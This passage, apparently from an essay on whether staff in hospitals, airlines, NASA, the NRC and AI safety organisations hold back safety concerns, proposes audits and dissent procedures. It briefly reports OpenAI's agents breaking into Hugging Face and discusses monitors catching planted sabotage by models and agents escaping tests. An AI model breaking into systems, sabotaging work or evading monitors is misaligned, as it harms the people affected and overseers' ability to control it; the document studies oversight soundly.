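Many organisations judge safety by the number of errors that staff report. This number can rise because a speaking-up programme is working, since it depends on both how many errors staff make and what share of them they report. Suppose staff on a ward make 100 errors a year and report 20 of them. After training, they make 70 and report half, or 35. Reports have risen by 75% even though errors have fallen by 30%, so a manager who looked only at reports might cancel the programme.

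In a study of eight hospital nursing units, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson expected the better-led units to make fewer drug errors, but their records showed more. Another researcher, who didn't know the error counts or the survey results, then observed the units and interviewed their staff. In the units with more recorded errors, people tended to talk more openly about mistakes. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably detecting and reporting more errors rather than making more. Eight units were too few to prove this, but the idea later became an important part of the research on psychological safety.

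Reports can also increase because a ward has become more dangerous, so an increase is not always good news. Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety and patient safety*, found only nine studies that compared psychological safety with objective measures, and drew no clear conclusion from them. In one, teams with more psychological safety reported fewer medical errors, the opposite of what Edmondson found. In a radiation oncology department, physicians felt the most psychological safety, but other professions were more likely to use the reporting system.

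Reports are easier to interpret alongside a count of events that people can't easily hide. *Exploring human factors in the operating room* describes a study by de Korne and colleagues of CRM-style training at a Dutch eye hospital. Reports of near misses went up, while operations on the wrong side settled at a minimum. That combination suggests more openness, since staff can keep quiet about a near miss much more easily than about an operation on the wrong eye. The VHA also counts adverse events and close calls separately. *Medical Team Training at VHA reduces rate of adverse events* describes 237 surgical incidents, of which 101 were adverse events and 136 were close calls.

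### What to measure instead

An organisation needs measures that don't depend on people's willingness to report. The most useful ones track each step from noticing a problem to correcting it, and then detect errors independently.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors that people notice | Run a drill, then ask each person privately | People may claim that they noticed nothing |
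| Share of noticed errors that someone challenges | Score a recording of the same drill | Staff may learn to expect a test |
| Share of challenges that get a check or a reason | Have an observer record the senior's reply | Seniors behave better with an observer present |
| Time from the first warning sign to the first clear objection | Time it on the recording | A quick objection may still be wrong |
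| Errors that staff didn't report | Have outsiders audit a random sample of records | Auditors miss errors that nobody wrote down |
| Unnecessary stops and mistaken challenges | Keep a short log with the reason for each | A low number may mean that people are afraid to stop |

Direct observation takes time but doesn't rely on what people say about themselves. In *The effect of teamwork training on team performance and clinical outcome*, Morgan, Hadi and colleagues (2015) had two trained observers watch 72 complete operations, including 35 in an operating theatre that served as a control. In *Effectiveness of classroom based crew resource management training*, Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues (2011) planned a similar approach for intensive care, with matched control units and a follow-up after a year.

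Independent audits are feasible on a larger scale. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* describes a study by Hofmann in 81 units at 42 hospitals, where coordinators collected figures on medication errors and urinary infections over three months. Units whose nurses rated the safety climate higher had fewer of both. The nurses who rated the climate weren't also estimating their own errors, but the study doesn't prove that a good climate prevents errors.

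Comparing an audit with staff reports can also give a rough estimate of the errors that both missed. Suppose an audit finds 40 errors on a ward, staff report 30, and 12 errors appear on both lists. Staff reported 12 of the auditors' 40, or 30%. If they report 30% of all errors, their 30 reports imply a total of about 100. The two lists contain 58 different errors, which leaves about 42 that both missed. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but a glaring error is more likely to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low. A ward that repeats the comparison each year can still see whether errors are falling or staff are just reporting a larger share of them.

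Airlines have an advantage here, because flight recorders capture unstable approaches whether or not the crew mentions them. An airline can therefore measure how often crews continue such an approach to landing, which happens thousands of times more often than a crash. This measure is useful only if the approaches it counts are more dangerous than others, so the airline should check that from time to time.

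The order in which teams are trained matters as much as the choice of measure. Large organisations usually can't train everyone at once, so they can draw lots to decide who goes first and have a fair comparison with those still waiting. The VHA trained its hospitals over two years and could have learned much more by drawing lots. A Dutch study, *The effect of a cluster randomised team training intervention*, staggered training this way for obstetric teams at five hospitals and the midwives around them, with records on 8,123 women. The organisation should also write down, before the first team starts, which measure will decide whether the programme continues. Otherwise, someone can find an encouraging figure afterwards, as the bowel surgery infections show.

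## How to find out whether people in AI safety organizations hold back

Airlines have flight recorders and hospitals have death rates, but nobody seems to have published the rate at which people hold back in any AI safety organisation. The public evidence consists of personal accounts, open letters, interviews and a few disputed dismissals, which can show that people sometimes hold back but not how often.

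"Holding back" also covers several different things, and evidence about one of them may say little about the others.

| Question | Evidence that would help | What people may mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Do people adopt senior figures' views? (deference) | Estimates they wrote down before hearing the senior's | A group in which everyone agrees |
| Do they hide their own views? (silence) | What they tell an outsider in confidence, compared with what they said in the meeting | A meeting without objections |
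| Do people suffer for speaking up? (punishment) | What happened to everyone who raised a concern, compared with similar colleagues who didn't | One dismissal that made the news |

Some AI safety researchers work on safety teams at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where they have managers, release dates and often valuable shares. Others work in independent research groups, which are mostly small and depend on grants, so their staff may worry more about a funder than a manager.

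### Do people adopt senior figures' views?

Everyone in AI safety has to defer to others on some questions. A researcher needs some view on when very capable AI will arrive, how it might go wrong, which technical approaches could help, and whether governments would agree to slow down. Becoming an expert on any one of these could take a career, so newcomers take most of their answers from other people.

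Borrowing someone else's view does the most damage when people don't mention it. Suppose a researcher chose a topic mainly because a respected senior figure works on it, but gives a polished technical argument when a visitor asks why the topic matters. After ten such conversations, the visitor may think ten people have examined the question when only the senior figure has. If the senior figure is wrong, all ten researchers are wrong too. A critic who refutes the technical argument won't change many minds, because it wasn't why anyone held the view.

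Some AI safety researchers think their field put too much early effort into technical work and too little into persuading the public and governments, partly because people deferred to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. One suggested remedy is for people to admit when they are deferring, for example by saying, "I think this mainly because Yudkowsky does, and here is the best argument I know." Listeners can then check what Yudkowsky argued.

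Others object that admitting it isn't enough. They say that people who planned to spend their careers on the problem had time to study the main strategic questions for themselves, and that some of the mistakes looked like mistakes at the time. The reply is that these questions are all hard, and a student can't settle every one before starting work.

Both sides have a point. A reasonable compromise is for researchers to think through the one or two beliefs that determine what they work on, because an error there could waste years. They can defer to others on everything else and say that they are doing so.

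The design effect formula used in the labour ward trial gives a rough idea of how much information a group can lose when people defer. If the opinions of n people have an average correlation of r, together they contain about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent opinions. With 100 researchers and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100 / 30.7, or about three. The 0.3 is invented, and some of any real correlation would come from people having read the same evidence rather than deferring.

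*Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, is the best evidence against widespread deference. The interviewer found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. Seven people at least partly accepted the usual story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model, and four expected something quite different.

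But the interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, so they should disagree more than the field does. The interviewer also asked them to answer from their own understanding and avoid deferring to others, so the interviews are a poor measure of how much they normally defer. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, took part. When asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made, several people mentioned a lack of independent thought.

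The interviewees were also chosen for their seniority, so the interviews mostly show that experienced researchers disagree with one another. Their juniors could still be deferring to them. If one lab's leader expects disaster and another's doesn't, and the juniors at each lab agree with their own leader, the field as a whole will look healthily divided.

### Do people hide their own views?

Researchers in the independent groups often know the people whose work they would be criticising, and meet them at conferences. A few funders pay for much of the work and tend to agree with one another. Someone may think a frank criticism has only a 3% chance of causing lasting resentment and still keep quiet, because a funder who resents it can turn down their next application. Neither the applicant nor anyone trying to measure punishment from outside would know whether the criticism or a weak proposal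 was to blame.

The people who work closely with a leader tend to share the leader's main assumptions, and they feel safe enough to object to details. A leader who hears these objections every week can easily conclude, wrongly, that everyone speaks freely. People who think the whole project is a mistake have probably gone elsewhere or never joined.

In 2021, critics of the field's main ideas about existential risk said that senior scholars had privately urged them not to publish, for fear of offending funders. The critics didn't know whether the fear was justified. A leading figure in the community replied that he was sorry to hear it and would be glad to fund more such criticism. Another outspoken critic has since described the community as more receptive than other academic circles.

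These accounts can be reconciled, because a funder may sincerely welcome criticism while the people who depend on the funder doubt it. In the earlier formula, K is the harm the speaker expects from speaking up, which can be much greater than the actual harm. An offer to pay for criticism should help, though mostly with people who already have something they want to publish.

In 2026, an independent researcher began recruiting junior staff at AI safety organisations for a four-minute survey on whether they censor themselves. No results seem to be public yet. The results will be hard to turn into a rate of self-censorship, because the invitation described silence as a systemic failure before asking about it, and people who feel silenced have more reason to reply. Suppose 200 of 1,000 juniors (20%) stay silent about important concerns. If 30% of them answer the survey but only 10% of the others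 do, 60 replies will come from juniors who stay silent and 80 from the rest, so the survey will show a rate of 43%.

The evidence from AI companies includes two open letters. In one, from 2024, 13 current and former employees called for more freedom to warn the public about AI. According to Fingaz's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, only seven gave their names. The 13 complained that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem. OpenAI staff had also objected to non-disparagement agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company.

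According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI answered that it valued rigorous debate and had an anonymous "integrity hotline". A hotline can help someone who is afraid of a manager, but it does much less for someone who has already told the company without result and wants to tell somebody else.

The other letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, suggests more openness. In it, nearly 1,400 tech company employees asked the US government in July 2026 to start planning for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories. Many people at AI companies will sign a statement that rapid progress is dangerous.

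However, their bosses signed it too, including OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer and Anthropic's chief executive, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Signing a letter that the boss has signed takes little courage, and some employees may have signed out of deference. We could learn more from the order of the signatures, since a junior who signed before any executive did was taking a bigger risk.

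Researchers also argue on online forums under their own names, sometimes with the most senior people in the field, so at least some are willing to disagree openly. But forum threads contain no record of the juniors who read them and decided not to post.

### Do people who speak up suffer for it?

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, one of the outside organisations that OpenAI had asked to examine it.

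The researchers published an open letter a week later. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) also report what each researcher says OpenAI told them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
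| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |
| Balesni | He was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" | Board members and executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

OpenAI, however, wrote that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but gave no specifics. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns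 or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also denied abandoning its safety commitments.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the answer depends on what the researchers shared, with whom, and what the rules were at the time, and neither side has published the documents. The researchers deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They also mention an allegation about a board-level memo, but say nobody at OpenAI ever raised that allegation with them.

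Koch, who works with AI whistleblowers, stresses the timing. OpenAI dismissed the three employees two days after its president signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to working with outside auditors or evaluators. The timing looks bad but is weak evidence about the motive, because a company that shares more with outsiders also gives its staff more opportunities to break its confidentiality rules. OpenAI's statement could also be true and still be worrying, because a rule about sensitive information can forbid staff from describing a danger to an outside evaluator.

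The dismissals may also have frightened other employees. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that until then staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". Their praise for the old culture is somewhat credible because people with a grievance have little reason to flatter the company, but it also makes the change look sharper. They gave no figures for how many colleagues were afraid.

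The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI was justified, because employees don't know what line the three crossed. If an employee values the job at 100,000 units and thinks a frank call to an outside evaluator carries a 0.1% risk of dismissal, that risk adds 100 units to K. If the employee's estimate rises to 2% after the dismissals, the risk adds 2,000 units, even if the company hasn't changed its policy. A clear written rule would help, and the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

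The dispute is also mostly about talking to outsiders, so even if the researchers are right about everything, their case doesn't show that juniors at OpenAI can't contradict their managers in a meeting.

OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it dismissed. Mowshowitz summarises his account in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said he had refused to sign a staff letter demanding the board's resignation. Mowshowitz warned that this was only one side, though OpenAI hadn't responded after more than a week.

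Several disputed cases are more troubling than one, but they don't show how often people are punished for raising concerns, because people who are thanked for it don't end up in the news. To calculate that rate, an organisation has to follow everyone who raised a concern and compare them with similar colleagues who didn't.

Suppose that 40 of a company's 200 safety staff raised a formal concern, and that the company later dismissed four of them (10%) and eight of the other 160 (5%). The rate is twice as high among those who spoke up, but even if dismissals had nothing to do with speaking up, at least four of the 12 would be among those 40 about 20% of the time. Most companies would therefore also need to look at milder, more common penalties, such as poor reviews, lost projects and slower promotion.

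### Does urgency make it worse?

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems people report.

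These two employees spoke up, but a deadline apparently outweighed their warning. The failure was in the listening, so an assertiveness course for them wouldn't have fixed it. Their case may still have made others quieter, because an employee who hears that such an email changed nothing will lower their estimate of q, the chance that speaking makes a difference.

There are similar complaints about Anthropic. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher there for three years, resigned in September 2026 and warned the public about AI in posts that 100 million people saw. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He gave up his shares to leave, which is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show whether he was right or whether colleagues who stayed were hiding similar worries.

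Coxon's remark also concerns how racing affects the work, which is a separate question from how it affects dissent. A team under pressure might cut corners after a loud argument that the worried people lost, or without any argument because nobody thought an objection was worth the delay.

Urgency could even make people speak up more. Someone who thinks disaster is close sees a larger H, the harm a warning might avoid, and may sacrifice much more to prevent it. This could explain Coxon's resignation and many of the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*. The experiments on deadlines and stress were too brief to show whether this effect outweighs the pressure to keep quiet.

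The evidence lacks a comparison of the same people with and without a deadline. A company could partly fill this gap by using its own records to compare the number of written objections per decision in the two weeks before each release with the number in earlier weeks. A drop near the release would be a warning sign. It could also have an innocent cause, such as the team having already fixed the problems, so someone would need to read a sample of the decisions and judge how many deserved an objection.

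### An audit that a group can run

A group can learn a good deal about whether its members hold back by using anonymous questions, written estimates and a planted-error test. Someone outside the chain of command should run all three and say in advance what the leaders will see. Leaders should see only totals, and none for groups smaller than about five. In a very small team, people will recognise one another's phrasing, so private conversations with an outsider may work better than a form.

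The questions should ask about specific events, because nearly everyone will agree that they feel free to speak.

| Question | What it measures | How to read the answers |
|---|---|---|
| "In the past three months, did you doubt a decision that affected safety?" | Whether a concern arose | Few doubts can mean good decisions, poor attention or deference |
| "Did you tell someone who could act, before it was too late?" | Silence | Count only the people who had a doubt |
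| "If you told nobody, what was the main reason?" | The cause of the silence | Fear, futility and haste need different remedies |
| "If you told someone, what did they do, and what happened to you afterwards?" | Listening and punishment | Look for small penalties as well as large ones |
| "Which belief behind your project do you hold mainly because someone else does? Who?" | Deference | If most people name the same person, a single mistake could mislead the whole group |
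| "Did a deadline affect whether you spoke?" | Urgency | Compare teams that are close to a release with teams that aren't |

It's better to leave out the question "Do you know anyone who suffered for speaking up?" because thirty people may say yes and all be thinking of the same case.

Suppose 36 of 40 employees reply. Twenty had a doubt, and eight of those told nobody, which gives a silence rate of 40%. If the four who didn't reply had doubts and kept them quiet, the true rate is 12 out of 24, or 50%. If they had doubts and voiced them, it's 8 out of 24, or 33%. The group should report the whole range, from 33% to 50%.

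A large organisation can protect people further by having each person toss a coin in private before answering "Have you kept a safety concern to yourself in the past three months?" Anyone who gets heads writes "yes" whatever the truth, and anyone who gets tails answers honestly, so a "yes" doesn't reveal whether that person kept a concern to themselves. If s is the true share of people who did, the share of "yes" answers should be about 0.5 + 0.5s. If 65% answer "yes", s is about 30%. The coin toss makes the estimate less precise, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points for 400 people and about 30 for 40, so the method isn't worth using in a small group.

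A group can use written estimates to tell whether its members deferred, stayed silent, or were honestly persuaded. Before a meeting, the group picks a question with a checkable answer, such as how likely a monitoring tool is to catch an agent that tries to disable it.

1. Everyone, including the leader, privately writes down a probability and one reason.
2. The organiser shows the group the leader's number without the reason, and everyone may privately revise their own.
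3. The leader explains the reason, and everyone may revise again.
4. The group discusses the question, and the organiser notes who voices a different view.

Suppose the leader writes 90% and an analyst writes 40%. The analyst moves to 70% on seeing the leader's number, then to 75% after hearing the leader's reason. The first move is deference, because the analyst closed 30 of the 50 points between them before hearing any argument. The last five points may be persuasion. If the analyst had stayed at 40% and said nothing in the discussion, we would count that as silence.

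A single revision towards the leader's estimate means little, because the leader often does know more. Over twenty or so questions, the group can check whether people's estimates became more accurate when they moved towards the leader's. If so, the deference was useful and the group may want to keep it, but otherwise juniors were discarding good information. The organiser should also measure how much the leader revises their own estimates after hearing from the others, since a leader who never does is a problem too.

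The same exercise can test the effect of urgency. The organiser randomly gives the group ten minutes for some questions and a full day for others, then compares how far people move towards the leader's view. This comparison involves the group's own members and the kind of decisions they really make, though a ten-minute deadline is very different from a year of competition.

In the planted-error test, a senior researcher goes through a plan with one colleague at a time. The plan contains a mistake the colleague could reasonably catch. For example, the share of attacks the monitor caught might be 98% in the summary but 89% in the table, or the plan might specify a test without internet access when the attached settings allow access. Everyone should agree beforehand to occasional drills but not know the dates. The senior researcher must correct the mistake before the conversation ends, and the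 plan must never affect a live system.

Afterwards, the organiser asks the questions that the trainers asked in Erlangen, starting with whether the person noticed the mistake. It also helps to have a junior researcher present the same plan to other colleagues, chosen by lot. These results are invented:

| | Senior presents | Junior presents |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues tested | 24 | 24 |
| Noticed the mistake | 12 | 16 |
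| Objected to it | 4 | 12 |
| Share of those who noticed and objected | 33% | 75% |

Here people were much less willing to correct the senior than the junior. If rank made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 5% of the time, so the group should repeat the test before relying on the result. Fewer people noticed the senior's mistake, too. This may be chance, or people may check a respected colleague's work less carefully, a form of deference the questionnaire would probably miss.

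The three methods are more informative together than separately.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Few doubts on the form, but large moves towards the leader's number | Deference | Whether the moves made people more accurate |
| Private estimates differ widely, but everyone agrees in the meeting | Silence | The reasons people gave on the form |
| People object but nothing changes | Poor listening | How the senior replied, and who made the final decision |
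| People miss the mistake whoever presents it | Poor attention | Whether anyone has the job of checking |
| People object in drills but not before releases | Urgency, or fear of real consequences | Objections per decision as the release date approaches |

A survey that finds no one holding back needs the most careful checking, because people who are afraid to speak up may also be afraid to answer. If one team's reply rate is far below the others', an outsider should talk to that team before anyone credits its manager with a good result.

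## How to adapt the norms to an AI safety organization

CRM relies on several features of a cockpit that a research organisation has only in part, so an airline's course alone won't be enough for a group whose members hold back from speaking up.

| In the cockpit | What carries over | What fails | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on board shares an immediate danger | Many researchers believe that a bad enough mistake could kill them too | The danger is distant, and any one decision adds little to it | Make a named person responsible for each risk |
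| The crew has an agreed procedure | Test plans, access rules and release criteria | Nobody has a checklist for choosing a research direction | Write down the reasons for the choice and what would change it |
| The crew soon learns who was right | A monitor either catches a planted attack or misses it | A bad strategy may take years to fail | Agree on an early sign to look for and a date to review it |
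| The crew has minutes to decide | An AI agent that escapes from a test needs an instant response | Most decisions take days or months, so phrases for emergencies sound odd | Use the extra time to collect private written views |
| Captains must keep passing tests | Seniors can take part in planted-error tests | Few research leaders face any test of their judgment | Record their forecasts and score them |
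| The airline promises not to punish honest challenges | Any organisation can make the same promise | The same few people may write references and award grants | Offer a route around the leader, and track what happens to those who use it |

The norms transfer most easily to operational work. Suppose an engineer is about to test how well an AI agent can break into computers, and a junior colleague notices that the test machine is online. The junior can say, "The plan rules out internet access, and this machine has it. Please stop the run." Anyone can check the junior's claim in a minute, so challenge phrases, stop rules and planted errors should work much as they do in an operating room.

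The lack of tests for senior researchers is easy to overlook. A captain who fails a simulator check can't fly passengers again until they pass one, so the whole crew knows that captains are fallible. A research leader may go ten years without a similar test. Scoring leaders' forecasts is probably the nearest substitute. If a leader was 90% sure of each of 50 predictions and only 35 came true, juniors have a specific reason to question the next one.

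### Disputes about strategy

Arguments about strategy have no agreed procedure and no quick feedback. Suppose a lab director assigns four of six researchers to monitor AI models' written reasoning for bad intentions. A junior researcher thinks future models will do their most important reasoning without writing it down. She can't point to a broken rule, and it may be years before anyone knows who was right. If she says only "I'm concerned", the director can agree with her and still leave the plan unchanged.

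A challenge like this needs written reasons and a date for review. One page is enough:

| Part | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Four of six researchers work on monitoring until June. |
| Objection | Newer models may plan without writing anything down, and the monitor would miss it. |
| Fact that both accept | The monitor caught 45 of 50 planted sabotage attempts by the current model. |
| Early sign of trouble | It catches fewer than 35 of 50 by the next model. |
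| What happens then | Two researchers move to methods that don't rely on written reasoning. |
| Review | 1 June, led by someone from another team |

When a junior disagrees with a director's plan, the director still decides, and the junior gets on with the work without repeating the argument every week. They have to agree beforehand on an early sign of whether the plan is working, because afterwards each of them could explain away almost any result. If they can't think of a sign that both would accept, the director should be less confident in the plan.

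Outcomes alone are a poor guide to who was right. If each of 20 releases has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, a junior who objects to all of them will seem wrong about 19 times. So the reviewer should also ask whether the reasons were good, given what people knew at the time.

### CRM in other industries

CRM has already spread to several industries, but there is little research on its use in them. *How Did Crew Resource Management Take-Off Outside of the Cockpit?* (Havinga, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 42 papers on CRM in shipping, air traffic control, nuclear power, and oil and gas. All but one named safety as a goal, but they differed on how CRM was supposed to improve it. Ten linked CRM to following procedures more closely, nine treated it as separate from procedures, and the other 23 didn't specify.

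The reviewers then looked for sound evidence of an effect, requiring a comparison, a statistical test, a proper account of the measurements and a sensible analysis. Only six results qualified, none of them from studies of shipping or air traffic control. Two were positive, one was mixed and three showed no effect.

The six results came from three studies, which took all their measurements right after the training. Both positive results concerned nuclear power operators. In one study, their attitudes improved. In the other, trained operators worked better as a team in a simulator, but they were also more experienced than the untrained group, and the course's designers scored them.

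The evidence for bolder claims is weaker. For example, a shipping company reported large safety improvements between 1992, when it introduced CRM, and 1996. But it was also running three other safety programmes, and accidents were falling throughout the industry.

Hardly anyone has properly tested CRM outside aviation, so this record doesn't show that it fails there. But an AI organisation can't rely on its success in other fields either. Havinga and colleagues want researchers to explain what they expect CRM to change, rather than just use the label. A manager should do the same. "We're introducing CRM" is too vague to test, but a manager can test the prediction that "juniors will object to at least half of the planted errors they notice".

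### Formal dissent at NASA

Engineers who design and approve spacecraft have more in common with AI researchers than pilots do. Both groups argue for weeks over incomplete data, and they often build something for the first time. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts, the investigation board recommended an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes the system that NASA eventually adopted. Engineers, safety specialists and medical staff have their own chain of command, parallel to the project managers', and anyone who objects to a decision can take a formal dissent up that chain.

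The procedure, as NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ’s* sets it out, has five steps:

1. The person raises the concern with the decision maker, normally before the decision.
2. If the decision goes the other way, the person can agree, disagree but fully support it, or file a formal dissent.
3. The two sides write a joint memo with the facts they both accept, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends.
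4. A manager at the next level decides, and the level above that is told about the dispute.
5. The dissenter receives the decision in writing and may appeal, if necessary as far as the head of NASA.

In urgent cases, the two sides can present the same information orally and write it down later. The dissenter alone judges whether the issue is important enough to justify the procedure, though NASA discourages people from using it when they could accept the decision.

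The joint memo is the part most worth copying. NASA found that writing a dispute down makes it less personal and often settles it before it reaches a higher manager. Hyde and colleagues say the technical authorities should also look for people who may disagree and help them make their case. They warn about "churn", in which people keep arguing after a decision but never file a dissent that would settle the matter.

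NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* mentions many dissents that led to changes, but NASA doesn't seem to have published how many people file one or how often they succeed. The 2024 crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule shows the procedure's limits. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the International Space Station, and managers and engineers then spent weeks arguing over whether the capsule's two astronauts should return in it.

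Investigators later interviewed 66 people, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. Some described yelling in meetings, and some felt NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The meetings had no published agenda, so people attended every one in case the decision was made there. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* adds that colleagues berated safety engineers while their microphones were muted.

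Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes the investigators' finding that people fell silent because the programme's leaders seemed to have made up their minds already. One interviewee recalled colleagues saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." A right to appeal does little for someone who thinks the answer is settled. The leaders would have helped more by holding back their own views and announcing when they would decide.

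The sceptics eventually got their way, after managers outside the programme insisted on more analysis, and NASA brought the capsule back empty. It landed safely, but another thruster failed on the way down, leaving only one backup. If that had failed too, a crew on board would have died. People on either side could claim that the landing proved them right.

### Dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

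The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has published more about how its staff use formal dissent. Staff who object to a position still under review can refuse to concur. If the agency has already adopted the position, they can file a "differing professional opinion". Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency makes thousands of decisions a year and that staff use these procedures about ten times or fewer.

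| Procedure | Earlier time, in business days | Target since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 | 11–15 |
| Differing professional opinion | 135, a target the NRC often missed | 11–21 |

The NRC hopes to save this time by ranking dissents by their importance for safety, checking whether it has dealt with each issue before, and freeing the staff who handle them from other work. Two trials of the new non-concurrence procedure took 7.5 business days on average. Two cases are too few to show whether the faster reviews are as careful as the slower ones.

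Speed matters to dissenters as well as managers, because an answer that arrives after two years rarely changes anything. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025), written for a group that wants faster reactor licensing, collects the views of former NRC commissioners, managers and staff. They valued the agency's dissent procedures but said some cases had dragged on for years. They also said some dissenters don't expect to overturn the decision and only want the agency to record their view.

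An AI organisation would benefit from the non-concurrence rule that a manager must summarise an objection in their own words and get the dissenter's approval of the summary before the case goes further. A manager who can't write a summary that the dissenter will approve probably hasn't understood the objection.

Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) gives worrying figures on reprisals. Three-quarters of the people in an NRC survey reported poor performance reviews after they raised objections, 63% felt excluded from work activities, 25% thought they had missed a promotion, and 25% reported verbal abuse. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The survey was probably small, since few people file a dissent, and those with a grievance had more reason to answer. But the NRC's inspector general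 confirmed several of the complaints about performance reviews.

Other staff seem to have noticed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15% of the workforce said they would raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion. Some of the others may prefer to talk to their manager. But the share who said they couldn't report a suspected violation of the law for fear of reprisal rose every year from 2010 to 2015, when it reached 13%.

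In January 2018, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) manager who had run both procedures for years completed a 100-page internal study of reprisals. Lochbaum (2018) cited it in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* as evidence that staff were afraid to speak up. Congress later required the NRC to report on what it was doing about the study's recommendations.

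An AI organisation that adopts formal dissent should track how each dissenter fares for a couple of years, and it shouldn't praise a team for having no dissents. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), one speaker pointed out that workers rewarded for being accident-free may stop reporting accidents. Similarly, a manager rewarded for harmony could discourage dissent.

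### High-reliability practice in AI companies

Some people want AI companies to learn from "high-reliability organisations", which run complicated and dangerous systems with very few accidents. The original research on them covered a nuclear power plant, air traffic control and a nuclear aircraft carrier. Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, considered these organisations' methods in *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022). He thought some would suit AI companies, including tracking small failures, auditing current practice and resisting simple explanations.

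Another of their principles, which researchers call "deference to expertise", is that the person who knows most about a problem should decide how to solve it, whatever their rank. Arnold saw a difficulty with applying this to AI, because the people best at designing a system may not be good at imagining how it could go wrong. A company could therefore give the design and the safety case to separate experts, just as chip makers have separate teams for designing a chip and finding its faults.

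Arnold's main doubt concerned feedback. Power plants and carriers do roughly the same thing every day, and a mistake tends to cause trouble quickly. AI research is less routine, and its mistakes tend to take longer to cause trouble. Arnold suspected that designing new aircraft or researching dangerous germs would be a better model, but didn't find good material on either.

One reason to start early is that such changes take a long time. Arnold found a report in which a group of hospitals claimed to have cut serious safety events to zero over nine years by adopting high-reliability methods. Arnold doubted the zero, but later used the nine years as a rough minimum for how long it takes to change an organisation's culture. If an AI company needs anything like that long, it has to start before its models are dangerous.

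One hospital group is weak evidence for any timetable, and a small AI team could change its habits much faster than five hospitals. But some preparations have to come early. A company that may need to pause a project should decide beforehand what its engineers will do during the pause. Otherwise they will worry about their jobs and press to restart, or leave for a competitor that hasn't paused.

Arnold then spent a couple of months trying to find out why safety-minded staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't put more emphasis on high reliability. This effort petered out, and Arnold doubted it had made much difference. Anthropic later published a policy that ties stricter precautions to more capable models, an approach apparently borrowed from biology labs. Arnold couldn't decide whether the policy had real force or was mostly for show, but thought it was plausibly a step in the right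 direction.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for a disclosure if they have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

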